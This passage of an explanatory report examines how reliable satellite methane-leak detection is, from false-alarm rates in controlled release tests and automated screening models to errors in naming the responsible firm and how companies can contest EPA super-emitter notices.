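If a regulator wanted 95% of flags to be correct without any human check, and accepted a recall of 58%, the model could make no more than about 56 false flags on the 2024 images. That is a false positive rate of 0.13%, just over a ninth of the model's rate at the strictest published setting.

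### Tests with metered gas

Controlled releases remove doubt about the labels. In a single-blind test, the researchers tell the people reading the satellite images whether the gas was on only after everyone has submitted an answer.

*Single-blind validation of space-based point-source detection...* (Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues, 2023) describes the first such test of satellites, held near Ehrenberg, Arizona, over 19 days in October and November 2021. The researchers released between 0.2 and 7.2 tonnes of methane an hour from a stack as five satellites passed over. Five teams from companies, universities and a research institute then read the images, knowing the site only to within 150 metres. In ten cases clouds or other problems spoiled the image, or the satellite took none. In the other 39 readings, the teams correctly reported methane 32 times, correctly reported none three times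 and missed it four times. No team reported methane that was not there, but the gas was off for only one image, from Sentinel-2, and the three correct reports of no methane came from three teams reading that image.

The 2022 test at Casa Grande, also in Arizona, was larger and harder. It ran from 10 October to 30 November and covered 82 passes by nine satellite systems, with smaller releases (up to about 1.5 tonnes an hour) and many more passes with no gas at all. Sherwin's group gave the six participating teams the exact coordinates but didn't tell them when gas would be released. The teams correctly reported methane 46 times and its absence 34 times. They missed methane 41 times, mostly in Sentinel-2 and Landsat images. Again, they never reported methane that was absent.

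Teams often disagreed about the same image, so whether a plume is reported depends partly on who analyzes the image. The company Orbio Earth was right about every valid Sentinel-2 pass, while a group from Nanjing University detected none of the Sentinel-2 releases. When cloud covered much of the area on 22 November, two teams correctly found a plume of 433 kilograms an hour, one reported no plume, and one discarded the image.

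Finding no false reports in 37 attempts is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the attempts were independent, an actual false positive rate of 8% would produce no false reports about 5% of the time. Several teams read the same images, so the evidence is weaker than 37 independent attempts would provide.

The conditions also helped the teams. Sherwin's group chose the site, a bare desert with only test equipment on it, as close to ideal for the satellites. The teams only had to judge whether one known stack was emitting, so a patch along the highway was unlikely to lead to a false report. All of the teams also received a satellite image of the site taken on 24 November, a public holiday when nobody was releasing gas. An analyst looking at an unfamiliar gas field may have none of these advantages. Sherwin's group notes that some of the submitted methane maps contain patches as strong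 as the real plume and similar in shape, and that the real one may be hard to identify without knowing where to look.

Mateo-Garcia's team later ran MARS-S2L on the Sentinel-2 and Landsat images from both tests. The model found every release above 3 tonnes an hour and five of the 13 between 0.75 and 2 tonnes an hour, which suggests that it will miss most leaks near the bottom of its range. It raised no false alarms, but only six of the images were from passes without a release. A model that wrongly flags 8% of clean images would have about a 60% chance of flagging none of the six, so this result is almost no evidence about the false positive rate.

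Measuring a low false positive rate would take a much bigger campaign. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 independent passes with the gas off and no false reports. The 2022 campaign covered 82 passes of all kinds in almost two months. Passes without gas use no methane, but each one takes the place of a pass that could test how small a leak the satellite can detect, which is what the people who run these tests have mostly wanted to know.

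A larger blind test appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Colman, Weise and Schonhardt (2026) report in the Politico article *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug* that satellite sensors detected leaks with 92% to 100% accuracy on clear days. Accuracy differs from the false positive rate. If the gas is on for nine passes in ten, a system that reports methane every time is 90% accurate but wrong on every pass without gas. The title of idw's *Spezielle Sensoren erfassen Methanwolken bei klarem Wetter nahezu lückenlos* (2026), a German press notice that seems to concern the same test, is about special sensors catching nearly all methane clouds in clear weather. That would concern missed plumes and leave open how often the satellites reported plumes that were not there.

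### What analysts reject in daily work

Results from daily operation are less tidy than those from any test, but they cover far more images. Besides MARS-S2L, the UN runs a model on images from three instruments that record many narrow bands: NASA's EMIT on the International Space Station, Germany's EnMAP and Italy's PRISMA. MARS-S2L examines small squares around listed sites, while this model scans whole scenes, which for EMIT are about 75 kilometres across. It can therefore find leaks at unlisted places, but it also scans a great deal of land where nothing is leaking.

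Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues tested automated plume detection on 200 full EMIT scenes containing 311 known plumes. Thresholding the methane map produced 79,273 false alarms. A single neural network cut that to about 3,600, and averaging the output of five networks cut it to 1,501, or seven to eight per scene. Averaging helps because networks that start training from different random values tend to make different mistakes on unfamiliar terrain but mostly agree about real plumes. The five networks together found 207 of the plumes, so only 12% of their flags were correct.

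The same five networks had scored far better on the small image tiles that researchers normally use for testing, about half of which contained a plume. On those tiles, 80% of the pixels they marked belonged to a real plume. That figure is a share of pixels rather than plumes, but much of the difference in performance probably arises because the tiles leave out cities, rivers and mountains.

In eleven months of operation, the system processed 25,024 scenes. Analysts confirmed 2,851 of the plumes it flagged and rejected 28,738, so about 9% of the flags they reviewed were correct. The share was 14% for EMIT, 8% for PRISMA and under 5% for EnMAP. Analysts also found 1,076 plumes that the model had missed.

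The 9% is a rough figure. Once an analyst has marked the real plumes in a scene, one click deletes all the other flags, so the rejections include many that nobody studied closely and perhaps a few faint plumes. But analysts can confirm a plume without finishing the scene, and the count leaves out false flags in unfinished scenes, which makes the 9% look better than it should. Another 112,778 flags were still awaiting review, more than three times the number analysts had dealt with.

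A physical check can remove many false flags before anyone reviews them. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (Růžička, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for EMIT at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Neural networks first outline possible plumes. The software then selects 40 points inside each outline and pairs each with a point outside that has a similar spectrum. Dividing the light inside by the light outside at each wavelength cancels most of the ground's effect and leaves the dimming caused by the gas. If the resulting curve is too far from methane's known absorption, the software drops the candidate. A road can be dark at some of methane's wavelengths, but it is unlikely to match the whole curve.

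In a trial on 3,175 scenes, every candidate that met the strictest limit matched a plume that analysts had already confirmed. The team then ran the system every day from 1 January 2026. By the end of March it had processed 7,976 scenes and sent 46 alerts, about one every two days. Analysts judged 43 correct and one incorrect. They could not decide on another, and the last may have been the tail of a plume that had drifted away from its source. This precision of at least 93% is far higher than any of the UN's models achieves without human help. The system achieves it by reporting only strong plumes with a clear spectrum, so it misses many smaller ones.

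The team also ran the system on about 46,000 scenes from 2024 and 2025, where the results were less clean:

| Outcome for 646 high-confidence detections, 2024–2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Plumes that NASA had already published | 366 |
| Real plumes that analysts had missed | 157 |
| Impossible to decide | 53 |
| Rejected on inspection | 37 |
| Rejected earlier by human reviewers | 25 |
| Still awaiting review | 8 |

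Analysts accepted 523 of the 646, or 81%, and rejected 10%. The other 9% are unresolved, so if the analysts were right, between 10% and 19% of the plumes are false. That assumption is doubtful, because reviewers often reject a detection for lack of evidence rather than because they know it is false. They will usually reject a methane signal in empty country with no equipment in sight, although a new well or a leaking pipeline can produce one.

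The researchers conclude from the 157 missed plumes that human reviewers may have overlooked at least a quarter of large plumes. If UN analysts miss plumes at a similar rate, some of the "false alarms" in the MARS-S2L test were real leaks, and the model's precision is somewhat higher than 31%. It is unlikely to be much higher, because Sentinel-2 and Landsat images are noisier than EMIT's and the model makes more than two false flags for every correct one.

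Some of the misses seem to happen because analysts with little time look hardest at places that have leaked before. In Australia, so many false plumes appear over quarries and mines that reviewers may have dismissed real ones there.

Another satellite pass often fails to settle a doubtful case. On 24 February 2026 the system reported a very large leak that EMIT had recorded three days earlier. The Carbon Mapper team pointed Tanager-1 at the site, and its image on 27 February showed no plume. The researchers still count the original detection as correct, since leaks often stop by themselves or are repaired. But a firm that received a notice about the leak could cite the later image, from a better satellite, in its defence.

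### Why people check before a notice goes out

The EMIT team estimates that an analyst needs only about ten minutes to reject a false flag, even in a difficult case. A false notice sends a firm looking for a leak that never existed, and a handful of them could ruin the system's credibility. The UN therefore has two analysts verify a plume and a third confirm it before notifying anyone. Detections for NASA's catalogue of EMIT plumes also go through three reviewers, each of whom can reject them.

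Three reviewers catch more false flags than one only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose each would accept 5% of false flags. If their errors were unrelated, all three would accept one false flag in 8,000, and probably none of the 3,225 false flags in the MARS-S2L test would survive. If the same look-alikes fooled all three every time, about 160 would survive, and more than a tenth of the confirmed plumes would be false. The truth is probably in between. Reviewers look at the same methane map, which makes their errors more alike, but they also check the wind, older images and photographs of the ground, and a mistake in the map is unlikely to agree with all of these.

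The EMIT researchers worry that analysts are more likely to confirm an ambiguous plume when equipment below it could be the source. This is a sensible rule of thumb, because leaks do come from equipment. But it means that human review is probably weakest at oil and gas sites, where the owner will receive the notice for a false plume. A spectral check is most useful in these cases because it doesn't depend on what is at the site.

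As the amount of data grows, it will be harder for people to review all of it. NASA's planned EAGLE-VSWIR mission will cover more than 35 times as much ground as EMIT, and the EMIT team estimates that searching its images by hand would take at least five full-time analysts. Automatic alerts look feasible now for the very largest plumes, but published error rates for smaller ones are still far too high to send notices without a person checking them first.

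Review also can't catch every error in a notice, since a notice about a real plume can still give an inaccurate emission rate or name the wrong firm. Some programs don't check the plume itself. Under the suspended American rules, only the people who reported a plume would be certain to check whether it was false.

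## How can a real plume lead to a wrong accusation?

A firm can be wrongly accused over a real plume if the gas came from a neighbour's site, if someone else runs the site where it was released, or if the release was legal. The image shows only that methane was in the air at one moment. Tracing the gas to a site, identifying the operator and establishing that the release was illegal depend on maps, weather models, company records and the law, and the evidence for these steps is often weaker than the evidence for the plume.

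### Six claims in one accusation

Suppose a regulator or campaign group says that a company broke the rules with a large methane leak. The statement is correct only if six claims are all true. The probabilities below only illustrate the arithmetic. Each is the chance that a claim is true if all the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Illustrative probability | Chance that it and every claim above it are true |
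|---|---|---|
| The gas was there | 97% | 97% |
| It came from this site | 90% | 87% |
| This firm runs the site | 90% | 79% |
| The rate was above the threshold | 90% | 71% |
| The release lasted long enough to matter | 80% | 57% |
| The release was unlawful | 60% | 34% |

Every claim in the table is more likely true than false, yet the accusation as a whole is wrong about two times in three.

The number of claims in the table that must be true depends on what the accuser says. A map that shows methane over a compressor station requires only the top two, and a map that also names the operator requires three. A notice under the suspended American program requires four, because the federal definition of a super-emitter event has no minimum duration. Only an accusation of a violation requires all six.

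A mistake about the site doesn't always lead to the wrong firm. The STOP Methane Project at UCLA's law school ranks the world's largest methane sources and tries to identify their operators. It traced a plume near Stanton, Texas, to one of two nearby facilities, according to Gizmodo's *Satellite images reveal mega leaks of potent greenhouse gas*. The pipeline company Energy Transfer operates both, so choosing the wrong one would have misdirected inspectors without changing which firm was named.

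### Where the gas came from

Analysts place the source where the plume starts, and they can disagree about that point even when they look at the same image. Eldering, Guanter and colleagues, in *Methane Plume Detection and Quantification Intercomparison Analysis Based on EMIT Measurements* (2026), gave four scenes from NASA's EMIT instrument to eight teams, which reported where each plume began, its outline and its emission rate. In one direction relative to the wind, the teams' starting points were spread over 50 to 110 metres in all but one case. In the other direction, the spread was 60 to 120 metres in 13 of 15 cases. An EMIT pixel is 60 metres wide, so the teams typically differed by one or two pixels. The group warns that using so few images limits how far the results generalise.

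In open desert, an error of 100 metres rarely matters because there is only one facility nearby. On a crowded oilfield, the same error can point to the wrong company. EPA uses a 50-metre radius to decide which operators a notice names, and that is no larger than the smallest spread in the EMIT comparison. If the reported point is 100 metres off, the notice can go to a neighbour while the firm with the leak truthfully replies that it has nothing within 50 metres. The notice also gives the coordinates to about 11 metres, far more precisely than the analysts can locate the source. Satellites with smaller pixels, such as Tanager-1, should locate sources more accurately.

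The outline of a plume can also affect which firms an analyst names. In *Algorithm Intercomparison Report*, a project for the European Space Agency, Buchwitz, Roger and colleagues (2026) found that research groups differ on whether separate patches of gas can belong to one plume. If two patches lie over neighbouring sites, one group might name one source and another group two. The groups agreed well on which plumes were present over a bright, even desert in Turkmenistan, but over the darker, more varied ground of the Shanxi coal mines in China, the number of plumes each group found depended much more on how cautious it was.

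### How much gas escaped

In most cases in the EMIT comparison, the teams' emission rates had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) of 30% to 50%. The Data Foundation, the Washington organisation that published the study, says the estimates "agreed within 30-50%", which makes the teams sound closer than they were. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average, and some estimates lie well beyond it. If eight estimates follow a bell curve with an average of 3,000 kilograms an hour and a coefficient of variation of 40%, the lowest would usually be around 1,300 and the highest around 4,700.

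The estimated emission rate is proportional to the effective wind speed, but when Eldering's group had all the teams use the same wind speed, the spread in their estimates didn't change drastically. The European project found a larger role for wind. Four groups estimated rates from 12 images taken by EMIT, EnMAP and PRISMA, and in some cases they chose wind speeds up to 2 metres a second apart for the same plume. With the EnMAP formula, increasing the wind speed from 3 to 5 metres a second raises the estimated rate by about 41%.

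Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the methane map. Each group has to calculate how strongly a unit of methane absorbs light at each wavelength, and Buchwitz and colleagues traced much of the difference between maps to choices in that calculation. In a few cases, one group's estimated emission rate was eight times another's. The groups' estimates still generally agreed within their stated uncertainties, because those uncertainties were wide.

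Error bars that are too narrow can be worse than wide ones. The French company Kayrros and a group at the Polytechnic University of Valencia both used images from the American GOES weather satellites to estimate methane releases in Mexico and Idaho. Their estimates differed by about 40%, but both groups stated uncertainties of only 3% to 6%, so at least one of them was wrong by far more than it had allowed for.

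The same two groups' estimates differed systematically by 76% for Sentinel-2 plumes from a gas field in Turkmenistan and a compressor station in the Permian Basin, and by 81% for Landsat plumes. The groups used the same source of wind data, and their effective wind speeds usually differed by only about 5%. Nearly all of the gap came from their different values for the plume's methane mass divided by its length. Averaging more images wouldn't remove the gap, so a firm's reported leak size can depend on which provider a regulator hires. *HyGAS* also warns that choices about the background, the plume's outline and the treatment of uncertainty can account for most of the spread between estimates.

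The EMIT comparison can't show which team was right, because nobody metered the gas, and all eight teams could be wrong even if they agreed closely. The European project had results from earlier controlled releases for two of the three scenes it studied in detail, both in Arizona. In the successor to the EMIT study, according to the Data Foundation, seven teams applied nine methods to EnMAP images of both metered releases and ordinary industrial plumes. The foundation's summary, *Methane Plume Detection and Quantification on Intercomparison Analysis* (2026), says the emission rates were roughly a tenth of those in the EMIT study, which would put them at about 200 to 1,500 kilograms an hour.

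The disagreement is most serious for small leaks. The plumes in the EMIT study ran from 2,000 to 15,000 kilograms an hour. Even if the smallest had been overestimated eightfold, its true rate would be 250 kilograms an hour, well above the American threshold of 100. For a leak whose true rate is 80, a 40% scatter would put roughly a quarter of estimates above 100 and trigger an unwarranted notice. For a leak of 120, about a third of estimates would fall below the threshold. The errors may be larger still for faint plumes, which are harder to outline. And because small leaks outnumber large ones, an estimate just above the threshold is more likely to be too high than too low.

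### Who runs the site

The lack of a complete, current database of owners keeps the UN's analysts from automating their notices, and it hampers American campaign groups too. Announcing a report on Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia, Earthworks counted nearly 100 emission events from 70 oil and gas sources and said the report identifies the companies likely responsible for "over half" of the plumes. A large minority of the plumes therefore have no company named as likely responsible, even though American public records are unusually good.

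UCLA's project ran into the problem on a more prominent list. In September 2026 it published *Methane Made in America*, which covers fifteen of the highest-emitting sources in three American oil and gas regions, with ten in the main ranking and five listed as "dishonorable mentions". The emission rates come from Tanager-1 images that Carbon Mapper processed. UCLA calls each company it names the "potentially responsible operator".

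The second-ranked source, in Eddy County, New Mexico, averaged 1.55 tonnes of methane an hour. UCLA first named Delaware Basin Midstream as the operator, but changed the entry to "undetermined" on 18 September after receiving information from the industry. *New Details Revealed* (UCLA STOP Methane Project, 2026) explains that the site was hard to identify because it had coordinates but no street address, no listed businesses nearby and no street-level photographs.

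A tip then pointed the researchers to an EPA record of a facility at roughly the same location, the Ross Draw Compressor Station. The record didn't name an operator, and its only directions were that the station was 16.48 miles southeast of the village of Malaga. The link to the record came from Earthworks, which had listed the station among the facilities of EOG Resources, a Houston oil and gas producer, when it named EOG its "Polluter of the Month" for July. UCLA checked this against state documents, and both a 2022 filing and an hourly gas statement from January 2026 listed EOG as the station's operator. On 6 October UCLA put EOG's name in second place.

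The evidence pointing to EOG is good but not conclusive. The two state documents come from the regulator's files, so they don't depend on the campaigners' word. The later one dates from about three months before the site's largest recorded plume, on 22 April 2026, and a sale in between is possible but unlikely. The match between the satellite's coordinates and the station is weaker, because EPA gives only an approximate location for the station. The October post's link to the site's plumes also mistakenly opens Carbon Mapper's map in eastern Kentucky, about 2,000 kilometres from Eddy County.

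Two other entries on the list were uncertain. UCLA assigned the seventh site to the Canadian pipeline company TC Energy on 18 September. The sixth, in Howard County, Texas, was still "undetermined" in October, and UCLA asked readers for tips. Within weeks of publication, UCLA had updated the operator of two of the ten sites and had not identified the operator of a third. Ten sites are too few to estimate an error rate, but these were among the largest and most closely studied sources in the country. A regulator sending notices about hundreds of smaller sources would probably do no better without access to private records.

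UCLA corrected its mistake openly. It replaced the name with "undetermined" before it had a better one, then published its evidence. Delaware Basin Midstream was still on the public list for up to two and a half weeks, and some people who saw it there may not have seen the correction. Later coverage can also drop careful wording. On 29 September, Smith (2026) covered the ranking for Greenpeace USA, which is fighting a lawsuit by Energy Transfer, in *Energy Transfer once again tops list of worst methane sources*. A picture caption in the article refers to facilities "operated by" Energy Transfer at the top-ranked site in Shreveport, Louisiana, where UCLA had written "potentially responsible".

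The ranking is also less certain than it looks. Energy Transfer's site came first with 1.56 tonnes an hour, only 0.01 ahead of the site in Eddy County. One organisation processed all the images, so any bias in its method probably affects both sites similarly, but errors in the wind estimates for particular days don't cancel. The satellite data can't really show which site emitted more, although most of the attention went to the one ranked first.

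### What one overpass can tell about duration

A single image gives only a rough minimum for how long a leak has been running, based on the time the gas takes to drift from the source to the end of the visible plume. If the plume is one kilometre long and the effective wind speed is 1.8 metres a second, the leak must have been running for at least about nine minutes. The image can't show whether the leak started ten minutes or ten months earlier, or when it stopped.

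Researchers still know little about how long super-emitter releases usually last. To find out, Carbon Mapper scientist Cusworth and colleagues (2026) flew over the New Mexico part of the Permian Basin between 30 April and 17 May 2024, in the survey that traced about half of emissions there to super-emitters. Releases generally lasted at least two hours, and 18 sources emitted throughout the campaign. Repeated flights easily miss short releases, so the survey may have undercounted them.

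A leak of 500 kilograms an hour releases 250 kilograms in half an hour and 84 tonnes in a week, but both leaks produce the same image. A firm that vented gas briefly during maintenance and one that ignored a broken valve for a week can therefore look identical on a public map.

Still, a plume caught by chance is more likely to come from a long release, since a long release gives the satellite more time to pass over. Suppose a site has 100 releases a year, of which 95 last 12 minutes and five last six hours. The short releases add up to 19 hours and the long ones to 30, so a pass that catches a release has a 61% chance of catching a long one, although only 5% of releases are long. This helps a regulator decide where to send an inspector, but a regulator who assumed that every plume came from a long release would be wrong about two times in five.

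Researchers can use one pass over a whole oilfield to estimate a region's emissions. If 20 of 1,000 sites are leaking when an aircraft or satellite passes, then about 2% of sites are probably leaking at a typical moment, whether individual leaks last an hour or a month. But researchers can learn very little from that pass about how long any one of the 20 sites leaked.

Repeat visits are the main remedy. UCLA Law's *Spotlight on the Top 10 Largest Persistent Methane Plumes in 2025* includes only American sites with at least three detections and with emissions on at least half of the satellite's observations. That rules out one-off releases but doesn't prove a continuous leak, because three detections could be three separate events. Most of these satellites also pass at about the same local time each day, so a site that vents every morning could look like a continuous leak.

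The average rate is also easy to misread. Tanager-1 detected three plumes at the Eddy County site, and the one in April reached 5.4 tonnes an hour. Three plumes averaging 1.55 tonnes an hour would add up to only 4.65, less than the April plume alone, so UCLA's average must also count passes on which the satellite detected nothing. Counting those passes is the right way to estimate how much a site emits over time, but a reader could mistake the average for a steady leak when the site was probably emitting much more on some days and little or nothing on others.

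### Whether the release was allowed

Operators sometimes vent methane on purpose, to make a pipe safe for repairs or to relieve dangerous pressure, and permits allow some of this. Cusworth and colleagues surveyed the Permian Basin for a 2021 study and found more than 1,000 large sources, about half of which they judged likely to be malfunctioning equipment, according to Carbon Mapper's *New Study Identifies Methane Super* (2021). By that estimate, roughly half the sources were working as intended. A malfunction isn't automatically an offence either. The state record that helped UCLA identify EOG also lists an emergency malfunction at the Ross Draw station, discovered on 25 January 2026, that vented or flared gas for 16 hours. The firm's duties depend on the cause of the malfunction, the permit and whether the firm reported it on time.

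Comparing plumes with firms' reports to the state is one way to test whether a release was authorised or declared. Two campaign groups, Earthworks and the Gas Leaks Project, did this for New Mexico, and Big Gas Polluters' *New Data Shows How New Mexico Can Leverage Satellites* (2026) summarises the results. The groups linked 166 super-emitter events between January 2025 and April 2026 to 121 facilities. A third of the plumes exceeded 500 kilograms an hour, and 105 of the events came from midstream operations, which gather, compress and transport gas.

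Few of the plumes matched the operators' reports. Among plumes at facilities with air permits, 2% overlapped with excess emissions that the operator had reported. Among plumes at facilities that report venting and flaring, 10% fell on a day with a significant reported event. Of the facilities that filed monthly totals, 47% reported no venting for the month.

The campaigners take these figures as evidence that satellites find problems long before companies or regulators know about them. That is probably true of many of the plumes, but the mismatch has other possible causes. A release that lasted half an hour may have been too small to count as a significant event. Some of the plumes may have come from a neighbouring facility, in which case the firm had nothing to report. A firm that hadn't noticed a leaking valve or a flare that had gone out could also honestly report that it had vented nothing.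 That firm may still have broken a maintenance rule, but hiding emissions would be a more serious charge.

Evidence from the ground can help distinguish an unreported leak from a lawful release. At six of the 121 facilities, infrared video suggested that the emissions had lasted longer than the satellite image alone could show. For the others, the firms hold most of the records that would make the distinction, such as maintenance logs and flare data.

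## How can a firm contest a finding?

Under the American program, a firm that thinks a notice is wrong has to prove it to the agency that sent the notice, usually weeks after the gas has dispersed. The burden of proof falls on the regulator only if it goes on to seek a fine. A firm named on a public map or in a ranking has no formal procedure for contesting the finding and can only ask the publisher for a correction or sue. Few records can show that nothing was leaking at a particular minute, so a firm can explain a plume much more easily than it can refute one.

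### Before the notice

The main protections at this stage don't involve the firm. EPA certifies the notifier, approves the detection method and reviews each notice before sending it on. Firms that objected to the rule itself had to petition for court review by 7 May 2024, according to the preamble in EPA's *Standards of Performance for New, Reconstructed, and Modified Sources* (2024). EPA warned there that firms could not challenge the rule's requirements later as a defence in an enforcement case.

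Industry won one safeguard while EPA was drafting the rule. Under the 2022 proposal, a third party's finding could have triggered a firm's duties before EPA reviewed it. Oil and gas producers demanded in IPAA's *Producer Associations Comments on 12.6.2022 NSPS* (2023) that EPA act as "gatekeeper" and hold third parties to the same standards as operators. The final rule gave EPA the gatekeeper role.

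EPA's check may be stricter than the rule requires. The rule would let EPA forward a notice whose estimate is barely above the threshold of 100 kilograms an hour. But according to EPA's *Super Emitter Program Form Logic*, a planning document for the program's online forms, staff also confirm that the facility is near the plume and that the rate exceeds the threshold with about 98% certainty.

If errors follow a bell curve, 98% certainty means that the estimate must be about two standard deviations above the threshold. For an estimate *E* with a relative error *s* (the standard deviation divided by the estimate), the condition is

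$$E\,(1 - 2s) \geq 100$$

With an error of 30%, the estimate has to reach 250 kilograms an hour to pass. With an error of 40% it has to reach 500, and with 50% no estimate would pass, however large. That would protect firms well against notices for leaks that are really below the threshold. But the formula uses the error that the notifier states. A notifier that claims an error of 5% needs an estimate of only 111 kilograms an hour, and the estimates of two research groups in the previous section differed by about 40% although the groups claimed errors of 3% to 6%. The check therefore favours notifiers that understate their uncertainty, unless EPA also questions the stated error.

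At the UN, the firm plays no part in the analysts' review and usually hears of the plume through its government.

### Answering the notice

A firm can miss its chance to contest a finding if the notice doesn't reach the right person. EPA invites operators to name the official who should receive notices for each facility. If an operator hasn't done so, EPA writes to whichever employee most recently filed something about the site, such as a drilling permit. EPA acknowledges that this person may have left the company or be on leave. The 15-day deadline still applies, and a firm that misses it may have its name published by default.

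The firm has four possible answers, and all of them require a signed statement that the reply is true.

| Firm's answer | What it has to supply | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| We have no oil or gas facility within 50 metres | Nothing more | The firm's part is over |
| We found the source | The source, whether federal standards cover it, and when the leak ended or will end | EPA publishes the report with the firm's name |
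| We looked and found no source | Certification that it made every check that applied | EPA publishes the report with the firm's name |
| The notice contains a "demonstrable error" | A claim of error, with evidence if it has any | EPA marks the claim as pending and reviews it |

Distance from the detected leak is a firm's strongest defence because proving it requires no evidence about the gas, but it works only if the firm is clearly somewhere else. A firm whose neighbour leaked 40 metres away has to investigate its own site and certify that its equipment was not the source.

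A firm that vented gas lawfully can't claim an error, because the notice correctly identified a release. It reports the release as the source and can add an explanation to the public record. Whether the release was lawful becomes an issue only if EPA later alleges a violation. A very short release isn't an error either. When industry groups asked for a minimum duration in a related emissions-reporting rule, EPA (2025) refused and argued that firms should report events above the threshold even if they last only 15 or 30 minutes. It pointed to about 5,000 oil and gas plumes above 100 kilograms an hour that Carbon Mapper had recorded in eight years, more than 400 of them above 1,000.

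A firm with a site nearby has the least paperwork if it claims an error, because it can then skip the questions on EPA's form about its search for the source. The rule still requires the firm to investigate, and the person who signs the reply must swear that it did.

### What EPA does with a claim of error

The procedure is on a web page, EPA's *How can owner/operators submit demonstrable error claims*, rather than in the rule. EPA marks the event on its public map as disputed while it reviews the claim, which it expects to take no more than three months. If it agrees, it removes the event from the map. If it disagrees, it records that it did not accept the claim. EPA may consider evidence that:

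- the event never happened;
- the rate was below 100 kilograms an hour;
- the notifier did not use the technology it named;
- the notifier knowingly gave the wrong date.

A firm cannot prove a notice wrong just by failing to find a leak. This puts the burden of proof on the firm, with good reason, since any firm could otherwise defeat a notice by waiting until a leak had stopped before looking for it. But it also makes it harder for a firm to contest a false detection, such as one caused by a patch of dark soil, because that firm will find no leak either.

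The review also does little to protect a firm's name. If a firm replies that it runs the site but that the plume wasn't real, it confirms that it is the operator, and EPA can then publish its name. In the example of a satellite pass on 1 March and a reply on 2 April, the firm could be named beside the disputed plume until early July, even if EPA eventually agreed that the plume wasn't real.

A firm that loses the first review can start a second by pressing a "report error" button on the map's website. EPA may then ask for more information or visit the site. This can make the second review more thorough, but EPA still makes the decision.

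GPA Midstream, a trade association for firms that gather and process gas, objected to this arrangement in July 2024 because no rule explained how EPA would judge an error, how a firm could ask for a judgment or how long EPA could take. An error can affect more than the map, because a firm that receives a notice may also have to add the event to its annual emissions report. GPA proposed that EPA presume that a notice was wrong, for reporting purposes, whenever the firm identified an error in it. That would have reversed the burden of proof and let firms decide for themselves whether a notice was wrong. EPA rejected the request in January 2025. By then it had published the web page, which answers some of GPA's procedural questions but binds EPA much less than a rule would.

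### Removing a notifier

A firm can also ask EPA to remove the notifier. The Code of Federal Regulations allows this only if the firm has received more than three notices with errors from the same notifier about the same facility. (The text then refers to EPA's review of "the three notifications", so it isn't clear whether three or four are needed.) The firm must provide evidence that the events did not occur, the notifier may reply, and EPA has discretion over the outcome. The petition can't challenge a detection method that EPA has approved.

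This right to petition covers very few of the errors a notifier might make. If a tenth of a notifier's notices are wrong and the errors are unrelated, the chance that four notices about one site are all wrong is one in 10,000. A notifier could send one false notice to each of 500 firms, and none of them could petition. Only EPA could act, using its separate power to remove notifiers that persistently send bad data. The petition does suit one kind of mistake, where a roof or a patch of ground looks like methane on every pass.

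### When someone seeks a penalty

If EPA asks a court to fine a firm, it has to prove its case, normally by showing that the violation more likely than not occurred. The firm can cross-examine the experts who read the image and ask the judge to exclude an unreliable method, so it is in a much better position than when it answered the notice. The standard still protects the firm less than it seems to, because courts usually apply it to each element of a case separately. An accuser could win on the illustrative figures in the previous section, even though the chance that all six claims were true was only about one in three.

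If the violation is a failure to answer a notice, EPA would not need to prove that the plume was real, so nobody would test the satellite evidence.

In California, an operator disputes a plume with the Air Resources Board, the agency that vouched for it, by reporting the results of its own inspection. If the board seeks a penalty, the operator can contest it at a hearing or in court, where the board has to prove the violation.

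Disputes in the EU will rarely be about a satellite image, because the operator usually finds the leak itself. If an outsider's complaint leads to an inspection, the inspector's findings replace the complaint as the evidence. EU law requires a national authority to hear a firm before deciding against it under EU rules, and the firm can appeal to a national court. A gas producer in Algeria or Texas has no obvious right to be heard, because the EU deals with its government and its customers instead.

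The UN imposes no penalty, so a firm has nothing to appeal. It can send its evidence to its government or to the UN's analysts and hope that they correct the record.

A firm named publicly can contest the finding with the publisher. This can work quickly, as when UCLA withdrew a company's name from its ranking after hearing from the industry, but it depends on the publisher's goodwill. The firm can also sue for defamation. In the United States, a company suing over a matter of public concern generally has to prove that the statement was false, and courts may also require proof that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A phrase such as "potentially responsible operator" is hard to prove false. Publishing the same map could be riskier under English law, which requires the publisher to show that the statement was true, although a company first has to show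 that it suffered or is likely to suffer serious financial loss.

### What a firm can offer as evidence

Most counter-evidence is gathered too late. In the example above, the operator receives the notice 17 days after the satellite pass and may not send anyone to the site until day 22. A camera survey that day shows whether the site is leaking, but not whether it was leaking on 1 March.

The results of optical gas imaging, which uses an infrared camera to make methane visible, also depend on who operates the camera. In a 2020 study of metered leaks that EPA reviewed, surveyors found 67% of the gas from continuous leaks, measured by emission rate, while those who had done at least 700 surveys found 85.5%. These were simulated equipment leaks, and a camera would probably not miss an ongoing release of 100 kilograms an hour. A camera survey that finds no leak is good evidence that a leak has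 stopped, so surveys are most useful for closing a case.

Operating logs cover the day of the detection, but the firm writes them, and they record only what somebody noticed. If a log shows workers emptying a pipe at 10:40 and the satellite passed at 10:45, the log explains the plume and so confirms it. An empty log shows very little, since nobody would log a valve they didn't know was stuck. Automatic data from a flare are better evidence, because a sensor can record when the flame went out even if nobody was there.

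Continuous monitors, which are fixed sensors around a site, come closest to recording emissions at the moment when the satellite detected the release. But producers' associations told EPA that these systems need a rolling 24-hour average to estimate a rate of 100 kilograms an hour with confidence. A release of 500 kilograms an hour for 30 minutes averages about 10 kilograms an hour over the day, so the monitor's daily figure would look harmless even though the satellite was right. The minute-by-minute readings would be more informative if the wind was blowing towards a sensor, but the firm would have to explain why they are reliable enough to support its defence when its own industry says they are too noisy to prove a violation.

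A clean image from a second satellite looks like strong evidence and often isn't. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the first detection was real, and the source, if real, leaks 15% of the time, which one study found to be typical of oil and gas sites. A second satellite passes several days later and sees nothing. If the second satellite would have caught any leak that was running, the chance that the first detection was real falls only to

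$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.85}{0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2} \approx 77\%$$

If the source would normally leak 90% of the time, the same clean image cuts the chance to about 29%. A second image therefore helps a firm contest a claim of a continuous leak but is nearly useless against a claim of a single release. An image taken within minutes of the first would be far stronger evidence, but such pairs are rare.

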